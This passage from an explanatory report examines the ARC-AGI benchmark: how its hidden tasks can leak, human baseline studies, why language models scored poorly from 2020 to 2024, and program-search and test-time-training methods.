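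The semi-private set is a compromise, because testing a company's model means sending the tasks to the company's own computers. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain the tasks but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It also compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. A wide gap can mean that the model has overfitted to the public tasks, and a gap that narrows over the years can mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking. The comparison is rough on ARC-AGI-1 because its public tasks are easier. When ARC Prize verifies an outside team's score, it accepts a difference of up to 10 percentage points.

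Each score someone receives on the private set reveals something about its hidden tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that the contests from 2020 to 2024 disclosed about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks. If a team adds a routine for completing symmetrical patterns and gains two points, it has learned that about two of the hidden tasks involve symmetry.

Keeping the test tasks secret does not stop a developer from training a model on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of new tasks, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with the leading models, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" while reasoning about a puzzle, although the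 prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its color code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but training on the public tasks alone could explain it, and it does not show how much of this training the model had received.

### How well people do

The usual human benchmark for ARC-AGI-1 is 98%, the higher of the two original testers' scores on the private tasks. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists it under "Human Panel", but it is one person's result, as the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out. Chollet's 2019 evidence came from three people he described as having high IQs. They worked separately, and each task was solved by at least one of them. Both results show that people can solve the puzzles, but they are weak evidence of how well a typical person would do.

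In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people across all 800 public tasks. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $10 each, plus a possible $1 bonus. Each worker got a short tutorial and usually five randomly chosen tasks, with three attempts at each. About 12 people tried each training task and about 10 each evaluation task.

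| Result | Training tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average accuracy, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average accuracy, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The averages and the bottom row differ so much partly because the bottom row counts a task as solved if any of the roughly ten people who tried it succeeded. If 30% of people can solve a puzzle and ten try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. So nearly every puzzle can have a solver even if no single person could solve nearly all of them. On the evaluation tasks, about a third of the workers solved everything they tried and 16.7% solved nothing.

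The average is uncertain too, because about a quarter of the workers on the evaluation tasks had incomplete data. Counting all the missing tasks as failures lowers the average to 55.9%, and counting them all as successes raises it to 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues also caution that their averages reflect how paid internet workers perform at that rate of pay, not a universal estimate of human ability.

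Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*, found that people averaged 83.8% on 40 of the training tasks. Ahn and colleagues gave their 75 training tasks to 40 people recruited through a university job board, with an experimenter watching over Zoom, and accuracy was about 90%. Among 220 online workers it was about 80%, even after the researchers excluded anyone who solved ten or fewer. The groups differed in more than supervision, but a gap this large on the same tasks suggests that motivation and recruitment matter a good deal.

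Estimates of how long the puzzles take vary even more. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. LeGris and colleagues measured 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the training tasks and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the evaluation tasks. Participants spent much of that time operating the grid editor. When LeGris and colleagues counted only the longer pauses in successful attempts, as a rough measure of thinking, the averages fell to 66 and 97 seconds.

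A machine that scores 65% on the public evaluation tasks is therefore about level with the average online worker and far behind the two original testers. Nobody has run a large human study on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks used for the official scores. These are probably harder than the public ones, so the average worker might well score below 64% on them.

### The test against its own guidelines

Before introducing ARC, Chollet set out requirements for a good test of general intelligence, and ARC meets several of them. He lists the priors it assumes, people can take it without training, and its evaluation tasks are unlike those in the training set. But he wrote that ARC "does not fit all of the requirements".

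**Validity** is the most serious gap. A test is valid if performance on it predicts performance elsewhere, and Chollet had no data on this for ARC. He expected that a machine able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. His evidence was that scores on similar IQ tests predict how well people do at other cognitive tasks. But he had himself argued that such inferences from people to machines are unsafe for chess, and the same argument applies to grid puzzles. Chollet called his expectation highly speculative and compared it to AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities. Researchers have since gathered evidence on whether high scores reflect the abstraction that ARC was meant to measure.

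In his guidelines, Chollet also writes that developers should not be able to raise a system's score by training it on unlimited data. He thought ARC's tasks would be hard to generate artificially, partly because he had made most of them by hand. A program that produces tasks limits their variety, and a developer might work out how the program operates. But others were still able to generate practice tasks, so making the test tasks by hand was a weaker safeguard than he thought.

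Chollet did not expect practice to help people, though he said someone should check. The results of Ahn and colleagues are consistent with his expectation. Over 75 puzzles, people started their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate. Tiredness may have hidden some learning, since a session could last two hours.

Chollet also worried that 1,000 tasks might be too few and too similar to rule out shortcuts. He planned public contests partly to find any shortcuts, and the first contest, in 2020, showed that brute-force search was one. The best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search. They concluded that nearly half of the private set might test computing power more than reasoning.

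The small number of tasks also makes scores imprecise. A system that would solve half of all puzzles of this kind could easily score from 40% to 60% on a particular set of 100. A difference of two or three points between systems on one hidden set is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring one would do better on new puzzles.

All-or-nothing scoring also loses information. A solver who understands the rule but colors one cell wrong gets the same zero as one who understands nothing. Chollet would have preferred a test in which the solver could keep asking for new inputs and getting feedback until it was reliably right. The solver's score would depend on how much feedback it needed, which is closer to his definition of intelligence. The third version of ARC moves in this direction by counting a player's actions.

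### Why the score is not the formula

An ARC score is the share of tasks solved, so it measures skill at ARC. It would track the formula more closely if every test-taker came to each puzzle with the same priors, received the same experience and faced the same generalization difficulty. The formula would then reduce to a weighted count:

Intelligence = average over puzzles of (w × s)

Here, s is 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for an unsolved one, and w combines the puzzle's value and required skill with GD / (P + E). The ARC score gives every puzzle the same weight.

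Equal weights can change the ranking. A test might have 60 easy puzzles with a weight of 0.1 each and 40 hard ones with a weight of 0.5 each. System A solves all the easy puzzles and none of the hard ones, for an ARC score of 60%. System B solves 30 easy puzzles and 20 hard ones, for 50%. But B's weighted average is higher, at 0.13 to A's 0.06.

Correcting for this would require each puzzle's generalization difficulty (GD), which Chollet did not have. He proposed estimating it from how many people fail the puzzle, then checking whether those estimates agreed with an approximation of GD. LeGris and colleagues have since reported human success rates for all the public puzzles, but these rates measure difficulty for people and may not apply to a machine with different priors.

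Unequal preparation is a larger problem, because reweighting the puzzles cannot correct for it. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that ARC limits the computation a system may use while solving but ignores its earlier training. Some entrants in the 2024 contest had trained on many artificially generated ARC tasks. Suppose one system has practiced on a million such tasks, another has seen only the 400 training tasks, and both score 50% on ARC. If the practice was relevant to the hidden puzzles, the formula would rate the first system lower, as it did the preloaded learner.

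## Why language models failed the test from 2020 to 2024

When Chollet ran the first ARC contest in 2020, no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. GPT-3 came out the same year and solved none of the public evaluation puzzles. By late 2024 the leading commercial models had got off zero, but not very far. Chollet and colleagues gave each of them the same simple prompt and one attempt at each puzzle:

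| Model | Semi-private puzzles | Public evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 18% | 21% |

The average online worker solved 47.8% of the public puzzles on the first attempt. Of the four models, only o1-preview was a reasoning model. It scored four points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the semi-private set, but that set's 100 puzzles are too few to show a real difference, and the two models tied on the 400 public puzzles. Writing out a long chain of reasoning was evidently not enough by itself to pass the test.

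Models grew much larger over these years. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. OpenAI and Google later stopped publishing these figures for their best models, but Meta continued to. Its Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, about fifty times as many as GPT-3, using more than a hundred times as much computation.

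The best contest score rose from 20% to 33% between 2020 and 2023, and little of that gain came from larger models. Chollet and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to better sets of hand-written grid operations for program search. MindsAI, the team that reached 33%, used a language model, but a small one that it retrained on each puzzle.

Larger models did somewhat better. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, gave the public puzzles as rows of digits to several of Meta's LLaMA models, which differ in size but had similar training. The version with 7 billion weights solved 7 of the 400 training puzzles at the first attempt and none of the 400 evaluation puzzles. The version with 65 billion solved 18 and 5. GPT-4, whose size OpenAI keeps secret, solved 59 and 15. The scores alone don't show whether this is the start of a rising curve, as a believer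 in scaling could argue, or whether larger models simply store a few more patterns that happen to fit, as a skeptic could say.

### Chollet's explanation

Chollet explained his view in full on 11 June 2024, the day the ARC Prize opened, in the podcast interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him why the largest language model of the following year would not simply solve the test.

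Chollet replied that a language model is a "big interpolative memory" that stores many small procedures, which he calls programs, during training. Given a question, it finds a stored program that fits, puts in the new values and runs it. He thinks this is enough for most tests, including GSM8K, a set of school math problems on which models were scoring about 95%, because a limited number of solution patterns covers all the questions.

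An ARC puzzle is supposed to need a program that nobody has stored. In the puzzle with the wall described earlier, the solver has to find the shapes, compare their sizes and slide the largest one until it touches the wall. A model may well have learned each of these steps, but it still has to combine them in a way it has not encountered, using three examples. Chollet thinks that a model with fixed weights can barely do this.

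He explained that training fits a very large curve to the data, and such a curve gives good answers only near the data. Adding text and weights widens the area the curve covers, which makes the model useful for more tasks, but the model does no better outside that area. In the terms of his 2019 paper, scaling increases skill but leaves generalization at the local level.

Chollet's example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. According to him, models could handle a shift of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine. The method is no harder for nine, so a model that had learned the method itself should have handled that shift too.

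The MindsAI system gave him better evidence. Jack Cole, who led the team, used a model with 240 million weights, about one seven-hundredth as many as GPT-3, and trained it on millions of generated puzzles. Patel put its score at about 35%. Chollet said it would score 1% or 2% without further training on each test puzzle. If so, most of the score came from that training rather than from scale or practice on similar puzzles. But training on a puzzle's examples may also help a model read that puzzle's grids, and the comparison can't separate this from working out the rule.

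Chollet and colleagues made the case more strongly in their report on the 2024 contest. They wrote that progress toward general intelligence had stalled and that no static-inference system that predicts the answer grid directly had scored above 11%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an apparent exception, since it scored 14% from a direct prompt in their own results, but the 11% may refer to the private puzzles, which commercial models could not attempt. Still, "stalled" seems too strong, because ordinary models had gone from nothing to 14% on hidden puzzles in four years, even if the scores were still poor.

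Fixed weights also don't prove that a model learns nothing. As a model reads the examples in a prompt, its internal activity changes, and this affects how it handles what follows. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that this counts as learning, though of a weak kind. Chollet's position in the interview was close to this. He agreed that language models generalize to some degree, and described what they do as a shallow recombination of stored pieces. For his argument to hold, the recombination must be too shallow for ARC, and scaling must not deepen it.

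### Grids as lines of text

Patel suggested instead that the models struggled with the input format. A person sees a colored picture, but the model gets a string of digits, which a person would struggle with too. Chollet answered that the grids are small, use only ten symbols and are easy to write out as a sequence. He also said that a model trained on some ARC puzzles can solve slight variations of them, so it must be able to read the format. This shows that a model can learn to read grids, but not that a model without that training already reads them well.

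Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, had already tested this. They made simple puzzles in two versions, one with horizontal shapes and the other with the same shapes turned on end. The rule is the same in both. But text runs from left to right, so the cells of a horizontal bar stay next to each other, while those of a vertical bar end up on different lines with other cells in between. The researchers then replaced the grids with lists of the objects in them, giving each object's color, size and position. GPT-4 solved this many of 50 puzzles of each kind:

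| Puzzle type | Horizontal, as a grid | Vertical, as a grid | Horizontal, as a list | Vertical, as a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

The fall from 46 to 1 is hard to explain as a failure of reasoning, since turning a puzzle on its side does not make its rule less familiar. The gap between the two versions almost disappeared with the lists.

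GPT-4 also struggled with puzzles in which every grid was a single row, so flattening it into text lost nothing. It solved only 12 of 50 puzzles in which a shape moves three cells along, but 49 when it was given the list of objects. It could apparently find the rule but lost track of the cells without the list.

Object lists helped GPT-4 less on real ARC puzzles. On 50 of the easiest, its score rose from 13 to 23, and on all 400 training puzzles it rose from 81 to 97, which still left about three-quarters unsolved. Even these gains somewhat overstate the model's ability, because deciding what counts as an object is part of solving many of the puzzles. The lists came from ARGA, an earlier puzzle-solving program, which divided each grid into objects in the way that best suited its own solution.

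Smaller changes to the input helped too. On the 50 easy puzzles, GPT-4 solved 5 when Xu and colleagues wrote the cells as digits with nothing between them, and 13 when they used color names and added two worked examples with the reasoning spelled out. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee let models try each puzzle as given, rotated by 90 degrees, and with its rows and columns exchanged. GPT-4's total on the evaluation puzzles rose from 15 to 32, though some of that gain would have come simply from having three attempts instead of one. People who build ARC systems have kept adjusting the format. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports comparing nine ways of writing a grid before choosing comma-separated values.

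### Large grids

A grid of 30 by 30 cells takes 900 symbols to write out, and one wrong symbol makes an answer incorrect. In the December 2024 blog post *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas, who had worked on the rotation experiments, sorted the puzzles by the total number of cells in their examples. Models before o1 did well on the smallest puzzles and badly on those with more than about 512 cells. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,000. Size did not affect how difficult the puzzles were for people.

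Larger puzzles might also have rules that are harder for a machine, so anokas tested the effect of size alone. He took 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had solved and doubled every row and column, which makes each grid four times as large but leaves the rule practically the same. The model solved 8 of them. Some failures were to be expected, since o1-mini is inconsistent. When it retried 57 puzzles it had solved before, at their original size, it failed about a third, leaving these 39. Its failure rate on the enlarged puzzles was much higher, at about four-fifths. The experiment doesn't show whether the model misread the larger grids or understood them and made mistakes while writing out the answer.

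If anokas is right, the low scores made models look worse at reasoning than they were, and a later model's score could jump once it could handle grids of about the usual size. He suspected that this explained some of o3's gain.

GPT-4 still failed most puzzles when the grids were small. Mini-ARC is a set of 149 puzzles on 5-by-5 grids, designed to be about as hard as the originals. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 35 of them (23%) from text and 45 with object lists. A model is unlikely to lose its place in a grid of 25 cells, so something else must account for most of those failures. A weakness in finding new rules is the obvious candidate.

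### Pictures instead of text

In 2023, Xu and colleagues gave the 50 easy puzzles as images to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. It solved 2, fewer than GPT-4 solved from text, which suggests that the text format was not the problem.

This may only mean that the models perceived the puzzles poorly. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate perception from reasoning. GPT-4o solved 8% of the Mini-ARC puzzles when given them as images. It solved 20% when it first described every image in words and then used those descriptions to solve the puzzle. It described each image without access to the others, so that no hint about the rule could get into the descriptions.

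Wang and colleagues also read the model's reasoning on 50 of the puzzles. Without the descriptions it failed 44, and they traced 39 of the failures to a misread image. They conclude that ARC-style tests may exaggerate how badly machines reason. But they assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, so a puzzle that the model misread and could not have solved anyway counts as a failure of perception. There were probably many such puzzles. With the descriptions, failures from misreading fell from 39 to 24, but failures of reasoning rose from 5 to 13, because the model read some puzzles correctly and still did not solve them.

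Models still had trouble reading grids from images well after 2024. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) reports a test in which models had to locate the filled cells in images of 15-by-15 grids. On plain black squares, Claude Opus scored about 30% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cells and false ones. Drawing gridlines raised this only to 33%. Images may introduce their own errors because vision models cut a picture into patches, which may not line up with the cells (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025).

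Other researchers propose removing language from the problem. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) treats solving a puzzle as turning one image into another. Wang and colleagues cite its large gains as support for the view that language models had the wrong representation. But the system also trains on each puzzle at test time, so Chollet could cite the result in support of his own view.

Greenblatt thought vision was an especially large weakness in GPT-4o, but not the only one. He wrote that a smart person given only the text version could do far better than GPT-4o by spending a lot of time on each puzzle. This is a good answer to the complaint that people would also fail if they had to read strings of digits. They would find it slow and unpleasant, but they could draw the grid on paper.

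Language models might also have failed because they were less familiar with this kind of material. Patel pointed out that people come to ARC after years of watching things bounce and fall and playing games like Pong, while language models had been trained mostly on prose and code. Chollet counted bouncing as Core Knowledge, which he said people acquire by the age of four and language models already have. Cole's model is the best evidence on whether familiarity matters. By Chollet's account, it had been trained on millions of generated puzzles and still solved almost nothing without further training on the puzzle it was trying to solve. Patel responded that results from such a small model are weak evidence of what a large one would do with the same training.

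These explanations are compatible with Chollet's, and the experiments suggest that both contributed. Trouble reading the grid lowered the models' scores considerably, perhaps by half on easy puzzles, but it does not explain why they also failed most puzzles that were small or came with the objects already picked out.

### The argument of June 2024

Few people had tried hard to solve ARC with a large model before the prize. Mike Knoop, who ran the prize with Chollet, said hardly anyone he asked had heard of the test. Patel showed a puzzle to friends who were experienced machine-learning researchers, and they told him a language model could of course solve it. They put a screenshot into ChatGPT, which didn't find the pattern. Chollet, however, said the big laboratories had tried ARC and kept quiet about their bad results.

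Patel argued for scale in the interview, partly as devil's advocate. His main argument was that MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems, had both looked very hard, yet models came close to the maximum on both within a few years. He said a model might solve a type of problem once in a thousand tries, then once in a hundred, then once in ten, and soon nearly always, and he asked why ARC should be different. Chollet replied that those tests reward memorization and ARC was designed not to, and that whether scale would work on ARC too was otherwise an empirical question.

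Patel also gave an example of a model learning something new. Google had given Gemini 1.5 a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate the language. Chollet assumed that it had found a suitable template in its vast training data. He said that if the model could really pick up new skills like this, it would do well on ARC, whose puzzles are much simpler. That is a fair challenge, but it uses ARC scores to decide whether a model learned in every other case, and those scores were low partly for reasons unrelated to learning.

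Patel and Chollet came closest to the real disagreement when Patel described what his more optimistic friends believed. These friends did not think a bigger model answering in one pass would be enough. They expected to add a slower, deliberate kind of thinking by using reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. They thought this would be fairly straightforward because pretraining had already supplied the knowledge for it to work with. Chollet agreed that such a component was needed and that a large memory would help, but he called the component "the very hard and unobvious part" and scaling the easy part. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much new invention the component would take.

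Their predictions followed from this:

- **Chollet** was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. He expected the winners to combine deep learning with program search, using a trained model's intuition to decide which programs to try.
- **Knoop** did not expect anyone to reach the contest's 85% target in 2024 and thought ARC would take years. He said that a closed commercial model scoring above 50% would probably change their minds about how much computation to allow.
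- **Patel's friends**, as he reported them, expected the missing pieces, and AGI with them, within a couple of years.
- **Patel** himself gave no date for ARC. Six months earlier, Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, had expected AI that could automate most cognitive labor by 2040, or much sooner, if scaling continued to work, and a far longer wait if it did not.
- **Greenblatt**, writing soon after the interview, predicted that ARC would be one of many tests that scale would solve. He meant larger models together with tools and careful prompting, and he had just reached about 50% on public puzzles by having GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each.

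Chollet had also said in advance which successes would impress him. He considered it legitimate to give a model a code interpreter, but cheating to generate millions of puzzles in the hope of overlapping with the hidden ones, because the model could then retrieve the answer. When Patel asked whether a model that reached 80% would put us on track for AGI, Chollet answered "quite possibly, yes", provided that nobody had trained it on material meant to anticipate the test.

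## Program search and training on each puzzle

The methods that first raised ARC scores all used test-time adaptation, either program search or training on the puzzle itself. The small puzzle below shows how each method works. Ouellette (2025) used the same rule in an experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, but the grids here are new.

```
         Example 1   Example 2   Example 3   Test

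Input    .R..        ...B        .GG.        ...R
         .RG.        ....        ...G        ..R.
         ....        ..BB        ....        .Y..

Output   ...R        .B..        ..GG        ?
         ..GR        ....        .G..
         ....        .BB.        ....
```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right and then move everything one column to the right. The correct answer is a diagonal line running down to the right, with two red cells and then a yellow one.

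### Searching a small language of grid operations

Brute-force search starts from a list of operations that the developer writes by hand. Suppose there are eight: mirror the grid left to right or top to bottom, rotate it a quarter turn, shift it one cell in any of four directions, and color every filled cell green. The system first tries the eight one-step programs. Mirroring left to right fails because, in the first example, it puts the top row's red cell in the third column instead of the fourth, and the other seven programs fail too. The system then tries the 64 two-step programs and finds that "mirror left to right, shift right" reproduces all three example outputs. It runs that program on the test grid and gets the answer.

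Longer rules are harder to find by search because each extra step multiplies the number of programs by eight. There are 32,768 programs of five steps and more than a billion of ten. Useful languages are also much bigger than this one. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe a language they built to generate practice puzzles. In its first version, a program picks out a shape in one of 50 ways, changes it in one of 48, and draws the result in one of 27, with two ways of deciding which cells touch. That makes 129,600 programs. Allowing one or two further steps raised the number to 88.4 million.

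Many of these programs do the same thing as others. For example, "shift left, mirror left to right" would also solve the puzzle above. Nguyen and Trinh discarded about 39% of the 89,600 candidates for their second version for behaving like another program, sometimes after a rotation or reflection. Skipping duplicates can save time, but the number of remaining programs still multiplies at every step.

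In the 2020 contest, the winner solved 20% of the private puzzles, while all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by this kind of search. The combined score was probably higher because entrants had chosen operations that suited different puzzles. The search needs no training data or large model, so scaling language models did not contribute to the 2020 scores, which depended heavily on the operations people chose. If the developer had included "mirror and shift right" as a single operation, the system would have solved the puzzle in its first round, and Chollet's formula would count that operation as a prior.

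A neural network can narrow the search by suggesting which operation to try next. Ouellette trained a small one from scratch for his system, GridCoder 2, which runs each operation before asking the network for another. After GridCoder 2 mirrors a grid, for example, the network can compare the result with the target, which may differ only by a one-column shift. He trained the network on 14 rules, including mirroring, shifting right and some combinations of these, then tested it on seven new combinations. GridCoder 2 solved 80% of the test puzzles. The same network solved only 10% when it followed its top suggestion at each step, so most of the success came from the search.

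However, this system's hand-written language has no way to pick out objects, and could express the rules of at most 18 of the 1,000 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of those. This is good evidence that search can combine known operations in new ways, but someone still has to supply operations that cover the puzzles.

### Having a language model write the programs

Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 system avoided the hand-written language by having GPT-4o write programs in Python, which can express any ARC rule. For the puzzle above, one program might only mirror the grid. The system runs it, finds the output one column out of place, and can show the model the wrong output next to the right one and ask for a correction. Other programs will be right the first time. The system keeps the programs that reproduce every example and uses their answers for the test grid.

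Greenblatt used GPT-4o to generate around 8,000 programs per puzzle and reached 50% on public puzzles, according to a summary quoted in *State of the art*, a set of notes on ARC methods. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he says this took about six days of work, including writing worked examples for the prompts and finding better ways to turn the grids into text. ARC Prize reported that he scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles with 2,048 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o had scored 5% on those puzzles when it gave the answer grid directly. The model's weights were the same both times, so the gain came from the sampling, the checking and Greenblatt's prompts.

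ARC Prize says that accuracy in this kind of search rises with the logarithm of the computation, as long as something outside the model can check the answers, so each doubling of the number of programs adds about the same number of points. If a doubling added three points, going from 43% to the contest's target of 85% would take 14 doublings, or about 34 million programs per puzzle. A better model needs fewer attempts because each one is more likely to be right. Search greatly improves a given model's results, but it still depends on the pretraining that taught the model to write code and guess sensible rules.

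Later systems chose their attempts more carefully. Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each built an evolutionary search, which generates many candidates, tests them on the examples and uses the best ones to produce the next generation. *ARC Prize 2025* describes Pang's system as evolving Python programs and building a library of reusable pieces as it goes, while Berman's evolves instructions in plain English. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists Berman's scores as 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, using xAI's Grok-4. Pang's were 77.1% and 26.0%, at an estimated $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

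Evolution only helps if the feedback rewards progress toward the solution. Ouellette tried an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system of this kind, with the small model GPT-4.1 mini and three minutes per puzzle. It solved only one of his seven rules. On a rule that colored the cells green and then shifted them right, it found the coloring at once but never found the shift. He had told the model to increase the share of cells that matched the target, but a correct step can lower that share. In the first example above, 8 of the 12 cells match at the start, and the correct first step, mirroring the grid, lowers the number to 7.

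### Training on the puzzle's own examples

Test-time training does without an explicit program. The system updates a network's weights on the puzzle's examples, and the network then predicts the answer grid. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, worked out a version that goes like this:

1. **Make practice puzzles.** Hide the output of the first example and treat the other two as the examples for it. Doing the same with each example in turn gives three practice puzzles, and reordering the examples gives more.
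2. **Transform them.** Rotate, reflect or recolor all the grids of a practice puzzle in the same way. Reflecting the puzzle above from left to right changes its rule to "mirror, then shift left", so the network has to get the direction from the examples.
3. **Train.** Adjust a small set of added weights on up to 250 of these practice puzzles, leaving the original weights alone. The next puzzle gets a new set.
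4. **Predict.** Have the network solve several transformed versions of the real puzzle, and reverse the transformation on each answer.
5. **Vote.** Take the three most common answers from each kind of transformation, then submit the two most common overall.

A system that writes programs can check them against the puzzle's examples, but one that predicts the output grid directly has no such check. Voting across rotated versions of the puzzle makes up for this, because a correct answer should be the same in every version once it is rotated back, while random errors will tend to differ.

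Akyürek and colleagues tested the steps on 80 public puzzles, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights that they had already trained on generated puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | about 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Without rotations, reflections and recoloring | 13 |
| Training on single input-output pairs instead of practice puzzles | 18 |
| One set of added weights shared by all puzzles | 22 |
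| Training only on the hidden output, not on the other examples' outputs | 26 |

The transformations made the biggest difference, which makes sense when a puzzle has only about three examples. The last version's score is too close to the full method's to show a real effect on 80 puzzles. The researchers also used the same 80 puzzles to choose their training settings, so the full method's score may be slightly too high.

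On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, a model with 8 billion weights improved from 18.3% to 47.1%. The score rose to 61.9%, about the same as the average online worker's 60.2%, when Akyürek and colleagues combined their method with BARC, another team's system that included a program writer. The combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that these puzzles differed more from what the models had trained on.

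Two teams did better in the 2024 contest, where systems had to run offline on the private puzzles. The ARChitects scored 53.5%. They also retrained a language model on each puzzle, but searched more thoroughly for the answer, as Nguyen and Trinh describe. Their system builds answer grids one symbol at a time and drops any partial grid whose probability falls below a cutoff. It then ranks the finished grids by the probability the model assigns them when the puzzle is rotated or reflected. MindsAI scored 55.5% with the retraining method that had impressed Chollet, but kept its code private, so the ARChitects took first prize.

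Size mattered less than one might expect among these models. Akyürek and colleagues' model with 3 billion weights did better than the one with 1 billion before test-time training, but afterward the two solved the same number of the 80 puzzles. But all of these systems started from a pretrained language model and trained on large numbers of generated puzzles, the kind of preparation Chollet had objected to.

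### Why programs and predictions solve different puzzles

BARC contained a program writer and a network that predicted the answer directly. The team trained both on puzzles from the same source, yet the network solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that the program writer solved. With Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training, that share rose to 73.5%.

The two methods fail for different reasons. A program applies its rule exactly, so it is good at counting and at repeating a step across a large grid. In the mirror puzzle, a correct program works just as well on a 30-by-30 grid, where a network that predicts the answer cell by cell is more likely to make a mistake. But some rules are hard to put into code. If a puzzle asks for the missing part of a damaged pattern, a person, and perhaps a network, can see what belongs there without defining exactly what counts as damage. Someone writing a program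 has to define damage precisely enough for the program to work on every example.

Contest teams therefore often use both. Nguyen and Trinh had a reasoning model answer first and then write a Python program, which their system checked against the examples. When the program passed, it usually gave a correct second answer, though passing doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

### Whether the network learns a new rule

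Akyürek and colleagues present test-time training as a way for a model to handle new kinds of problems. Ouellette disputes this because Akyürek's group used a pretrained model and tested it mostly on public puzzles, so the model might already have been trained on those puzzles or others much like them. The 47.5% score on the semi-private set addresses part of this objection, because those puzzles were not online. However, the model could still have learned similar rules from the generated puzzles.

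To find out, Ouellette gave a test-time training system the same 14 rules as GridCoder 2 and tested it on the same seven new combinations. His system was Omni-ARC, which took second place in the 2024 contest with a model of half a billion weights. He removed its pretraining and its practice variants separately:

| Version | All seven rules | Mirror, then shift right |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, variants and test-time training | 90% | 100% |
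| Pretraining and variants only | 50% | 100% |
| Variants and test-time training only | 36% | 70% |
| Test-time training only | 10% | 10% |

The model reached 70% on the mirror puzzle because its practice variants had already given it the rule that was supposed to be new. One of the 14 training rules was to shift the grid up and then mirror it top to bottom. Turning those grids on their side, as the practice variants did, changes the rule to "mirror left to right, then shift right".

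Ouellette concluded that test-time training mainly brings out knowledge a model already has. The 50% and 90% results support this, since the pretrained model evidently had useful knowledge that it could not apply without extra training. The 10% result is weaker evidence. A network trained on only 14 rules may just learn to recognize them, since little in its training requires it to infer rules in general. The same method might do better on new combinations if the network were trained on a wider range of rules.

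### Small networks trained from scratch

*ARC Prize 2025* uses the term "refinement loop" for any process that repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. Examples include evolving a program and test-time training, which improves a network's weights instead of a program. In 2025 several researchers applied such loops to very small networks with no pretraining.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 weights and starts from random values on every puzzle. It trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The goal of training is to find the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. In the mirror puzzle, a rule that produces the outputs from the inputs would be shorter than a list of the 12 cells in every output. The rule also fills in the missing test output, so a network that compresses the examples well should get the answer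 too. This approach is close to the idea of algorithmic complexity behind Chollet's formula.

CompressARC scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but the system reached them without training on other puzzles, so it is hard to argue that test-time training can only bring out earlier knowledge. The network's design does include some priors, such as treating rotated or reflected grids alike, but Liao and Gu did not train it on examples of the rules.

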